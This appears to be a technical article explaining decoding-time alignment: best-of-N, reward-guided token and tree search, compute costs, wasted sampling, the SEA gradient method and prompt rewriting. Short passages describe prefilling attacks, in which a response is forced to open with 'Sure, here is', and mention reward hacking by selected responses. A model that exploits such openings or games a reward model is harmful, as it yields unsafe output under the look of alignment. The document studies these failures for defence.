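# Reducing wasted search over language model outputs during alignment

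## How a reward model guides a search over responses

Decoding-time alignment, also called inference-time or test-time alignment, steers a language model toward responses that people prefer without changing the model's weights. The language model (the *base model*) generates several complete responses, or *candidates*, to a prompt. A second model, the *reward model*, scores each candidate, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

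The approach is simple but expensive, because the operator pays for every candidate response, including many that were never likely to be chosen, and the user reads only one. How that money is spent depends on how the language model and the reward model work and on when the candidates are scored.

### The two models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and everything generated so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token to append to the text, and the process repeats until it picks an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

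*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) reviews the usual decoding rules. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a good continuation that starts with an improbable word. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p (top-p). A temperature setting makes the draw more or less random. A search over responses normally relies on sampling, because greedy search produces the same response every time it is repeated.

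A probable response need not be a helpful one, which is where the reward model comes in. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that stands in for human preference. The common design, according to Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, is a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The training data are pairs: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

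$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward model's score. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change it. The scores therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but the training gives no reason to compare them across prompts.

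In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on a public dataset of conversations with 112,000 training examples, each containing a preferred and a rejected response. The model agreed with the annotators on 74.58% of validation pairs. A search that strongly favours high scores therefore also favours responses that the model mistakenly scores too high.

### Why search instead of fine-tuning

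The more familiar use of a reward model is in training, where reinforcement learning adjusts the base model's weights until its ordinary samples score well. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for leaving the weights alone. Fine-tuning needs computing power and labelled data, and it can overwrite the model's existing knowledge. Many companies do not release their models' weights. An operator can also change the objective by replacing the scorer instead of retraining the model.

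These reasons are good, but they don't all apply in every case. Sampling whole responses and ranking them works with a closed model because it requires only the finished text. Pan and colleagues concede that intervening during generation often requires access to the model's internals. The cost argument also depends on traffic. An operator pays for fine-tuning once but for search on every query, so fine-tuning is probably cheaper when traffic is high enough.

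In one direct comparison, search produced slightly lower-quality responses than fine-tuning. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared its tree search with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. DPO scored higher on four of five base models, with 4.82 to 4.78 on Llama-3-8B and 4.86 to 4.50 on the much smaller GPT2-XL, where the gap was widest.

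### The objective

Both routes, training and search, usually aim at the same target. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability that the base model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability under the distribution we would like to sample from. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of responses drawn from $\pi$. The second is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to responses that the base model rarely produces. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more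 heavily. Without the penalty, the best $\pi$ would produce only the highest-scoring responses, even if they scored high only because the reward model was wrong about them.

The maximizer has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the formula using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y|x)$ to zero gives $r - \beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + 1) + \lambda = 0$, and solving for $\pi$ gives the exponential. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a neater argument by rewriting the objective as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log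 Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is at most zero and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique solution.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose only three responses are possible, with base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the new probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, and the response that the base model produced one time in twenty now comes up about half the time. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring response that the base model can produce; as it grows, the base model comes back unchanged. (Readers who go to the literature should check the convention. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), among others, writes $\exp(\beta r)$, so that a large $\beta$ there means a strong pull toward reward.)

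The formula multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability however good it is. Search can therefore find only responses that the base model could already produce.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens. In practice, one can instead sample responses from the base model and reweight them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its scaled reward. Drawing one response from a sampled pool using such weights is called soft best-of-N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats both this method and plain best-of-N, described below, as ways to pursue the same KL-regularized objective.

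### Best-of-N

Plain best-of-N drops the weights and keeps the winner:

1. Sample N complete responses to the prompt from the base model, independently of one another.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

If N is 4 and the scores are 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.1, the user gets the second response. With N = 1 the procedure is ordinary sampling. Raising N raises the expected score and moves the output further from the base model, so it has roughly the same effect as lowering $\beta$ in the formula. The N required depends mostly on how rare good responses are.

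*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-N as widely used but vulnerable to reward hacking, in which responses get high scores without being better. The method is popular because it needs almost no tuning and a server can generate the candidates in parallel, since they don't depend on each other. Its drawback is that the reward model scores each candidate only after the last token, so a candidate that goes wrong in its first sentence uses as much computation as an equally long one that is selected.

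### Scoring before the response is complete

The obvious remedy is to bring the reward model in earlier, while the response is still a *partial response*. An early attempt, ARGS, did so at every token. At each step the algorithm of Khanov and colleagues takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and computes

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v]),$$

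where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the base model's own score for token $v$, $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and the text so far, and $w$ sets the weight of the reward. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest sum and moves on. A second version samples among the k tokens in proportion to $\exp(s/\tau)$, with $\tau$ a temperature.

With k = 10 and w = 1.5 on a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy search. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the results. Judgments from GPT-4, which served as an outside judge, are stronger evidence. It preferred the ARGS response or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons, although counting ties inflates that figure. Increasing k from 10 to 40 tokens made little difference. Raising w helped only up to a point, after which the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy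 weight favours tokens that look good immediately at the expense of the whole response.

ARGS is limited because it extends a single text one token at a time and never goes back. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial responses at once. Classical beam search keeps the most probable ones. The alignment version keeps those with the highest reward, and it extends them in blocks because a single token provides little information for scoring. Ding and colleagues ran such a version, chunk-level beam search, as a baseline with 4 partial responses, 4 continuations of each, and blocks of 5 tokens. Each round produces 16 extended texts, and the search scores them all and keeps the best 4. After ten rounds, it has a 50-token response.

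Beam search still can't return to a text that it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for computer Go, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recount. The root of the tree is the prompt, each node is a partial response, and each *branch* is one way of continuing it. The search repeats four steps, which *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) sets out in general form:

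1. *Selection.* Start at the prompt and follow the most promising branch at each fork until you reach a partial response that has no continuations yet.
2. *Expansion.* Let the base model add one or more continuations there.
3. *Simulation.* Let the base model complete the response from the new node, and score the result. This trial completion is a rollout.
4. *Backup.* Pass the score back up the path, updating the average score and the visit count of every node on it.

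Everything turns on what "most promising" means in the selection step. A search that always follows the branch with the best average so far (exploitation) will settle early on a decent opening and never find out that another was better. A search that spreads its visits evenly (exploration) spends most of its budget on poor openings. The standard rule, UCT, adds a bonus for neglect:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s_p)}{N(s)}}.$$

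$\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average score of the rollouts through node $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s_p)$ are the numbers of visits to the node and its parent, and $c$ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $c = 1$ and a node has 20 visits, with branch A averaging 0.8 over 15 of them and branch B averaging 0.6 over the other 5. The formula gives 1.25 for A and 1.37 for B, so the search tries B despite its lower average. If B still averages 0.6 after three more visits, its value falls to 1.23 and A's rises to 1.26, so the search returns to A.

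Many systems also weight the bonus by the base model's probability for the branch. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) describes the resulting search as one that first favors probable, rarely visited continuations and later favors high-value ones.

A rollout takes a lot of compute because it generates text to the end of a response just to score a node near the beginning. Text-generation systems often skip rollouts. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) skips them for efficiency and instead estimates the value of a partial response with a value model left over from reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues score partial responses using the difference in log-probability between two small language models, one aligned and one not. They also pass the *maximum* score below a node up the tree, instead of the average. The average makes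 sense in Go, where an opponent will contest every line of play, but their system returns a single response, so a branch is worth as much as the best response in it. On the sentiment task with Llama-3-8B, switching from the maximum to the average cut the score from 4.80 to 3.29. Exploration constants between 1 and 2 worked best, while smaller values made the search settle too early and larger ones made it erratic.

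The benefit of tree search for alignment is less clear than its mechanism. Wei and colleagues find large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but usually marginal gains in open-ended generation, which includes most alignment prompts. Ding and colleagues report more favourable results. On summarization with Llama-3-8B, ordinary decoding scored 1.57, best-of-16 scored 1.43, chunk-level beam search 1.89 and their tree search 2.19. But those scores came from a reward model with 72% validation accuracy, and on instruction-following, beam search beat tree search on two of eight base models according to both reward models used as judges. The advantage of tree search seems real on these tests but limited in scope.

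### Counting the cost

The *budget* of a search is the computation allowed for one query, and N alone is a poor measure of it. Wei and colleagues propose reporting separate figures for generation, evaluation, verification and elapsed time. They estimate computation using the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes.

The table applies this kind of accounting to a 50-token response. The settings for best-of-N and beam search come from the sentiment experiments of Ding and colleagues, and the ARGS row uses k = 10. The counts are calculated from those settings and exclude the prompt.

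| Method | Tokens the base model generates | Reward-model calls | Tokens scored, rereading each text in full | Tokens scored, reusing earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 800 | 16 | 800 | 800 |
| Chunk-level beam search (4 × 4, blocks of 5) | 800 | 160 | 4,400 | 800 |
| ARGS (k = 10) | 50 | 500 | 12,750 | 500 |

Best-of-16 and the beam search both handle 16 texts at a time and generate 800 tokens in total, but the beam search calls the reward model ten times as often. If the base model and the reward model have 8 billion parameters each and the reward model reprocesses every text from the start at each call, best-of-16 takes about 26 trillion operations and the beam search about 83 trillion. Storing the reward model's intermediate results between calls removes this difference. The same storage reduces ARGS from 205 trillion operations, the most of any method in the table, to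 9 trillion, the fewest.

The size of the scorer matters just as much. The two small models in the sentiment experiments have 124 million parameters each, so even rereading the 4,400 tokens adds only about a sixth to the computation needed to generate text with an 8-billion-parameter base model. But *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) points out that the reward model is often as large as the base model or larger. Wei and colleagues report that across studies of reasoning tasks, using roughly 20 to 30% of the computation for evaluation gave robust gains.

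Latency, the time the user waits, depends on which steps can run in parallel. Sixteen independent candidates take about as long as one if the hardware has room for all of them, plus a single round of scoring at the end. Beam search with blocks of 5 tokens has to stop ten times for scores, and ARGS stops after every token, so it can be slow despite its small operation count. Tree search is harder to run in parallel, since each pass needs the visit counts and scores from the previous one. Ding and colleagues give the time of their search as $m(T_{\text{strong}} + K\,T_{\text{weak}})$ for $m$ passes with $K$ new branches each, where the two $T$ terms are the times for one run of the base model and of the small scorer. This is correct for one-token branches, but a five-token branch requires five sequential runs of the base model, which multiplies the first term by five.

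The last limit is memory, which must hold both models at once, along with the stored intermediate results for every partial response still being considered. The tree also grows with $m \times K$. An operator short of memory can compress the weights or move one of the models off the graphics processor, but each response then takes longer.

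## Why many candidates and branches are wasted

The compute figures above include every token, whether or not it helped to find a better response. *Ineffective exploration* is compute used on candidates or branches that neither become the returned response nor improve the choice of response.

A rejected candidate isn't necessarily wasted. Best-of-16 always rejects fifteen candidates, and without them it would be ordinary sampling. Suppose a user asks for a plain-English summary of a lease and the base model writes sixteen. One is clear and accurate but slightly worse than the winner. Nobody could have known that in advance, so generating it was a necessary part of the comparison. Another repeats an earlier candidate almost word for word, and a third gets the length of the lease wrong in its first sentence, then continues for four hundred words. The operator could have saved most of the compute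 spent on the last two without making the returned summary any worse.

The same goes for branches. In the UCT example above, the three extra visits to branch B may have produced nothing that the user would read, but they showed that A was better. Waste is avoidable only if information available before or during generation already showed that the compute was unlikely to help. The line between avoidable and unavoidable waste isn't sharp, because a method that guesses which candidates will lose will sometimes discard a winner.

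### How many samples a rare response needs

Sampling is expensive when good responses are rare. Let $p$ be the probability that a single response from the base model is good, by whatever standard the operator applies. One draw misses with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one good response}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, use this formula to argue that best-of-N works badly with weak base models. For a 95% chance of at least one good response, $(1-p)^N$ must be at most 0.05, which gives

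$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.01$ the right-hand side is 298.07, so the operator needs 299 samples.

| $p$ | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 16 samples contain a good response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.6% |

For small $p$, the required number of samples N is about $3/p$, so doubling $p$, for example by rewriting the prompt, halves N. Yuan and colleagues write that N grows exponentially as the base model weakens. This holds because they measure weakness by the log-probability of a good response. N grows only in inverse proportion to $p$ itself.

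The formula gives the chance that a good response is somewhere in the pool. Best-of-N returns that response only if the reward model ranks it first, and the ranking can be badly wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Going from 100 samples per problem to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a reward model had to pick the answer without an answer key, the better method's share of correct picks rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Almost all of the extra 9,900 samples per problem were ineffective exploration, even though many were correct.

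### Why good responses can be rare

A long response involves many decisions, such as which facts to include, how to order them and when to stop. Suppose that a good response requires twenty decisions to go well, and that each does so independently with probability 0.8. All twenty go well with probability $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, so the operator needs 259 samples for a 95% chance of at least one good response. If each decision goes well with probability 0.9 instead, the probability of a good response rises to about 0.12 and 24 samples are enough, about nine-tenths fewer.

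The independence assumption ignores how later decisions depend on earlier ones. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that struggle to correct themselves after a flawed opening. Suppose the first decision goes well with probability 0.8, and each of the other nineteen goes well with probability 0.95 if the first did and 0.2 if it didn't. Each decision still goes well 80% of the time overall, but all twenty now go well together about 30% of the time, so nine samples are enough instead of 259.

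Assuming independence can therefore make search look much harder than it is. It also obscures the fact that, in the second version, a bad first decision gives the operator early warning that the rest of the response will probably be bad too. Finally, it treats all decisions as equally open, although a base model is nearly certain of many tokens and spreads its probability over several continuations only at a smaller number of high-entropy points.

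A separate assumption, that the *draws* are independent of one another, holds up well. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed five runs of a small Llama model on 500 MATH problems, with 256 samples per problem in each run. The success rate on each problem varied between runs barely more than expected from sampling noise, and they estimated the correlation between attempts at 0.0007.

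The value of $p$ varies from one prompt to the next, so plugging an average $p$ into the formula gives an answer that is too optimistic. Brown and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems in a programming-contest dataset with one sample each. If every problem had that same $p$, 10,000 samples would solve 86% of them, but the model actually solved 7.1%. The low average apparently combined a few problems that the model solved occasionally with many that it almost never solved.

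*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives how slowly further sampling finds good responses for the remaining prompts. If the density of prompts near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for some positive $b$, the share of prompts without a good response after $N$ samples each shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$. For a single prompt with $p = 0.01$, every 69 additional samples halve the chance of having found no good response. Across a set of prompts with $b = 0.5$, halving the share without a good response requires quadrupling the total samples per prompt, from 100 to 400, then to 1,600 to halve it again.

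### Diminishing returns on the reward

So far a response has been either good or bad. Reward models give graded scores, and the return on each extra sample falls there as well. If the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score of the best of $N$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

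Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. Any of the $N$ draws can be the largest, which gives the factor $N$, and the other $N-1$ must all fall below it, which gives the power of $\Phi$. The integral is a special case of the formula for ranked samples in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*. The values of $m_N$ below come from a table by the University of Washington, and the last column is calculated from them.

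| $N$ | $m_N$ | Gain per added sample since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.02 |

The second sample adds about thirty times as much as each of the last sixteen. For large $N$, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximation of $m_N$ whose leading term is $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows extremely slowly. It would take roughly 3,000 samples to double the gain from 16.

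Real reward scores may not be normally distributed, but the formula's prediction is close in at least one case. Yuan and colleagues report that, for a 1-billion-parameter model, the best reward on a set of harmful requests averages −9.59 with 8 samples and −8.07 with 32. These figures imply a $\sigma$ of about 2.35, and the formula then predicts about −7.4 for 64 samples, compared with the reported −7.16.

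The formula also shows that an operator could raise the expected reward by increasing the mean $\mu$ instead of drawing more samples. Going from 16 samples to 32 adds $0.30\,\sigma$ to the expected reward, so raising $\mu$ by that amount has the same effect as the sixteen extra responses. When $\sigma$ is small, the search is nearly pointless because the best candidate scores little better than the average one.

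### Duplicates, failed openings and equal budgets

Near-duplicates are one reason for a small $\sigma$. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models each write 16 solutions to each of more than 100 problems in mathematics and science. They then compared every pair of solutions that a model wrote to the same problem, about 12,000 pairs per model. For most models, more than 80% of pairs reached the same final answer, and for GLM-4.5-Air, 94.5% did. Bay and Yearick found less repetition in their smaller model, whose 256 samples on a problem typically amounted to about 13 different answers, on a measure that gives little weight to rare ones.

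Some of this repetition can be useful, although Tu and colleagues call it wasted compute. A system that decides by majority vote uses agreement between samples as evidence. Two solutions with the same final answer can also differ in how well they explain it, and a reward model can be used to choose between them. Repetition is most clearly wasteful when the reward model scores practically the same text again. Alignment prompts usually call for open-ended prose, where exact repetition is presumably rarer than in mathematics, so the 80% figure does not apply directly.

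Search also wastes compute by finishing responses that have already failed. Suppose an operator generates 16 candidates of 500 tokens each, and 12 of them go irreparably wrong within the first 50 tokens. The remaining 450 tokens of those 12 make up 5,400 of the 8,000 tokens generated, or about two-thirds.

Safety tests suggest that an opening can be impossible to repair. In a *prefilling attack*, an attacker forces the response to begin with a few compliant words, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. Yuan and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests and found that best-of-N failed more often as the forced opening grew longer. Every candidate starts with the same opening, so drawing more candidates offers little protection.

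Giving every prompt the same number of samples also wastes compute. A budget of 16 is three times what a prompt with $p = 0.5$ needs for a 95% chance of success, while a prompt with $p = 0.01$ will probably fail even with all 16. In Yuan and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, sampling one response per request gave 4 harmful responses out of 520 (0.77%). Best-of-64 gave the same number after generating nearly 33,000 additional responses. An adaptive budget, which sets the number of samples for each prompt, could have avoided most of that extra generation.

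### Weak base models and the gradient alternative

Base models without such training have the opposite problem, because they rarely give safe responses to harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues measured how rare these responses are on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. For each request, they found the smallest N at which best-of-N produced a response that a separate classifier judged safe, and compared that N with the base model's log-probability for good responses. N was larger when good responses were less probable. The formula predicts this, so the result mostly confirms that low $p$ is a real obstacle on these prompts.

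At NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, Yuan and colleagues presented an alternative called Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA). Instead of drawing more responses and hoping for a better one, SEA takes a response and changes it in the direction that raises the reward. It aims at the distribution $\pi^*$ introduced earlier. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response, the slope of $\log \pi^*$ depends only on $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$, and SEA never has to compute $Z(x)$. The procedure works as follows:

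1. The base model generates a response, and SEA keeps its *logits*, the raw scores for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. The base model and the reward model process these logits, and SEA computes the gradient of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$, which gives the direction of fastest increase.
3. SEA moves the logits at all positions a small step in that direction and adds random noise, a technique known as Langevin dynamics:

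$$y^{(n+1)} = y^{(n)} + \eta\,\nabla_y\!\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{(n)}|x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y^{(n)})\right] + \epsilon^{(n)}.$$

4. After a fixed number of steps, SEA turns the logits back into text, and the base model revises the text to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is the noise. (The paper has a minus sign before $\eta$, but under its own definitions that would lower the reward, so it is probably a mistake.) SEA works on logits because text is discrete and has no gradient. It scores a response using the top token at each position, but computes the gradient using the smooth probabilities. SEA updates every position at once, so a later step can still change the first word, whereas ordinary sampling can't change a word it has already generated.

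The main experiments compared SEA, run from four starting responses, with best-of-N on three LLaMA models trained to follow instructions but not on preferences, and on the instruction-tuned 1B model discussed above. A 3-billion-parameter reward model guided all the methods. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench for the three weaker models.

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
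| Single response | 65.96 | 50.77 | 14.42 |
| Best-of-8 | 49.23 | 32.12 | 11.73 |
| Best-of-32 | 43.65 | 28.27 | 8.65 |
| Best-of-64 | 43.85 | 28.27 | 8.85 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 24.81 | 23.65 | 6.35 |
| SEA | 5.58 | 6.92 | 3.85 |

Doubling best-of-N from 32 to 64 samples did not improve safety on any of the three models, although the average reward kept rising. SEA cut harmful responses by 87% relative to best-of-64 on the 1B model. The 77.51% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to chunk-level beam search, the next-best method. Beam search also samples from the weak base model, but it scores partial responses along the way, and it did much better than best-of-64. So part of the failure of best-of-N here comes from waiting until the end to score.

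SEA's lead was less consistent outside safety. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using the instruction-tuned 1B model, it reached 58% accuracy against 57% for best-of-64. On MATH, it reached 32%, compared with 16% for best-of-64 and 27.5% for a single response, so selecting by reward gave worse answers than not selecting at all. However, the average reward on MATH was lower for best-of-8 than for a single response, which cannot happen on average if both use the same sampling settings. The single responses probably came from a different decoding rule, so comparisons with them are rough.

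SEA and best-of-64 took similar amounts of time. With the 8B model on two A100 graphics processors, best-of-64 took 7.3 seconds per request, and 8.85% of its responses were harmful. SEA with four starting points took 5.8 seconds for 10 steps, with 4.04% of responses harmful, and 9.2 seconds for 50 steps, with 3.85% harmful. SEA needed about 48 gigabytes of memory per processor, compared with about 28 for best-of-64.

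It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from following the reward. When Yuan and colleagues ran SEA on the 1B model from a single starting point without the reward term, harmful responses fell from 65.96% to 31.15%. Restoring the reward term brought them down to 13.65%, so about two-thirds of the total drop occurred without any reward gradient. Yuan and colleagues credit the random exploration of Langevin dynamics. The base model's final revision might also contribute, since rewriting a harmful text gives the model a second chance to produce a safe one, but the experiment did not test the revision separately.

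The most serious doubt about SEA comes from a later comparison on a stronger base model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, SEA did worse than best-of-64 on all five measures. Under prefilling attacks, where SEA should have an advantage, attackers succeeded 42.2% of the time against SEA and 34.3% against best-of-64. On helpfulness, a judge model gave SEA 7.34 points, best-of-64 8.67, and the base model's ordinary responses 8.03. Lin and Zhang attribute SEA's poor results to incoherent text caused by changing the logits directly. They note that relying on the base model to repair the text makes the method depend on that model's abilities again.

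Lin and Zhang were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune SEA carefully. But Yuan and colleagues' own examples support the complaint about fluency. One SEA answer calls the Higgs boson "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model". A classifier that checks only for harm would not penalize that sentence.

The two sets of results are compatible if SEA helps mainly when $p$ is very low. If a model gives harmful responses to two-thirds of harmful requests, best-of-N has few good candidates to choose from, and even a somewhat clumsy refusal is a clear improvement. Best-of-64 has plenty of good candidates when the model usually responds well, and changing their logits can easily make them worse. Sampling is a poor way to find very rare responses, but the SEA experiments do not show that gradients are better in general.

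## Refining the prompt before any response is sampled

*Prompt refinement* changes the user's prompt before the base model responds, whereas best-of-N and tree search keep the prompt fixed, even if it rarely leads to good responses. A rewriter, usually another language model, turns the user's prompt $x$ into a new prompt $x'$, and the base model then samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x')$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The base model's weights stay the same, but the probability of every response changes. A response that the base model would give to $x$ once in a thousand attempts may be its usual response to $x'$.

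*P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how governments can use fiscal and monetary policy to combat recessions. Llama-3.1-8B answers in 42 words, naming higher spending, lower taxes and a larger money supply. The rewritten prompt asks for "a detailed explanation" and for specific actions to stimulate growth, manage inflation and maintain financial stability. Given this prompt, the same model writes a ten-point list of about 350 words, covering interest rates, quantitative easing and cash transfers. Repeated sampling from the original prompt might eventually have produced such a list, but the rewritten prompt explicitly asks for one.

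A rewriter can produce different rewrites of the same prompt. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, write $\rho(x'|x)$ for the probability of each rewrite, which makes the overall probability of a response

$$\tilde{\pi}_\rho(y|x) = \sum_{x'} \rho(x'|x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x').$$

This is a weighted average over rewrites, so the chance $p$ that a single response is good is also an average, and a few bad rewrites can pull it down.

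### When refinement pays for itself

Suppose refinement raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10. By the sample-count formula above, the operator then needs 29 samples instead of 299 for a 95% chance of at least one good response. With a fixed budget of 16 samples, the chance of success rises from 15% to 81%.

Let $C$ be the cost of refining the prompt, $c$ the cost of generating and scoring one response to the original prompt, and $c'$ the same cost for the refined prompt. If the search needs $N$ samples without refinement and $N'$ with it, refinement saves compute when

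$$C + N'c' < Nc.$$

If responses to both prompts take the same amount of computation, this becomes $C/c < N - N'$, so the rewrite must take less computation than the responses it saves. This condition is usually easy to meet. For example, a 3-billion-parameter rewriter producing 60 tokens uses about a twentieth of the computation that an 8-billion-parameter base model uses for a 500-token response.

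The length of the responses matters more. In the recession example, the refined prompt made the answer about eight times as long. If compute is proportional to length, 29 such responses take as much compute as 232 short ones, which is still less than 299 would take. But if the original prompt already had $p = 0.5$ and refinement raised it to 0.9, the number of samples would fall only from 5 to 2, and those 2 would take as much compute as 16 short ones. Refinement would then waste compute, although the user might still prefer the longer answer.

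This calculation assumes that every rewrite is equally good. Suppose instead that half of the rewrites give $p = 0.2$ and the other half, which misread the request, give $p = 0.001$. The average is still about 0.10. If the operator picks one rewrite and draws 29 responses from it, the chance of getting at least one good response is only 51%, because half the time all 29 responses answer a bad prompt. Using a fresh rewrite for each response brings the chance back to 95%, but requires 29 rewrites.

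Refinement can also make responses more alike. In the experiments of Trivedi and colleagues, rewards varied least with refined prompts. Suppose a rewrite raises the mean reward by $0.5\sigma$ but shrinks the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $0.7\sigma$. With 4 samples, the best response to the refined prompt scores $1.22\sigma$ above the original mean on average, compared with $1.03\sigma$ for the original prompt. The two are about equal at 16 samples, and at 32 the original prompt scores higher. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with majority voting in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*. An operator should therefore compare prompts at the number of samples the search will draw.

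### Training a rewriter

Refining prompts at query time takes the least compute when a small model, trained for the task, rewrites each one in a single pass. An early example is *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023). They started from public datasets in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for whatever made the preferred one better. After filtering out badly formatted rewrites, they had about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts, which they used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to turn an original prompt into its rewrite.

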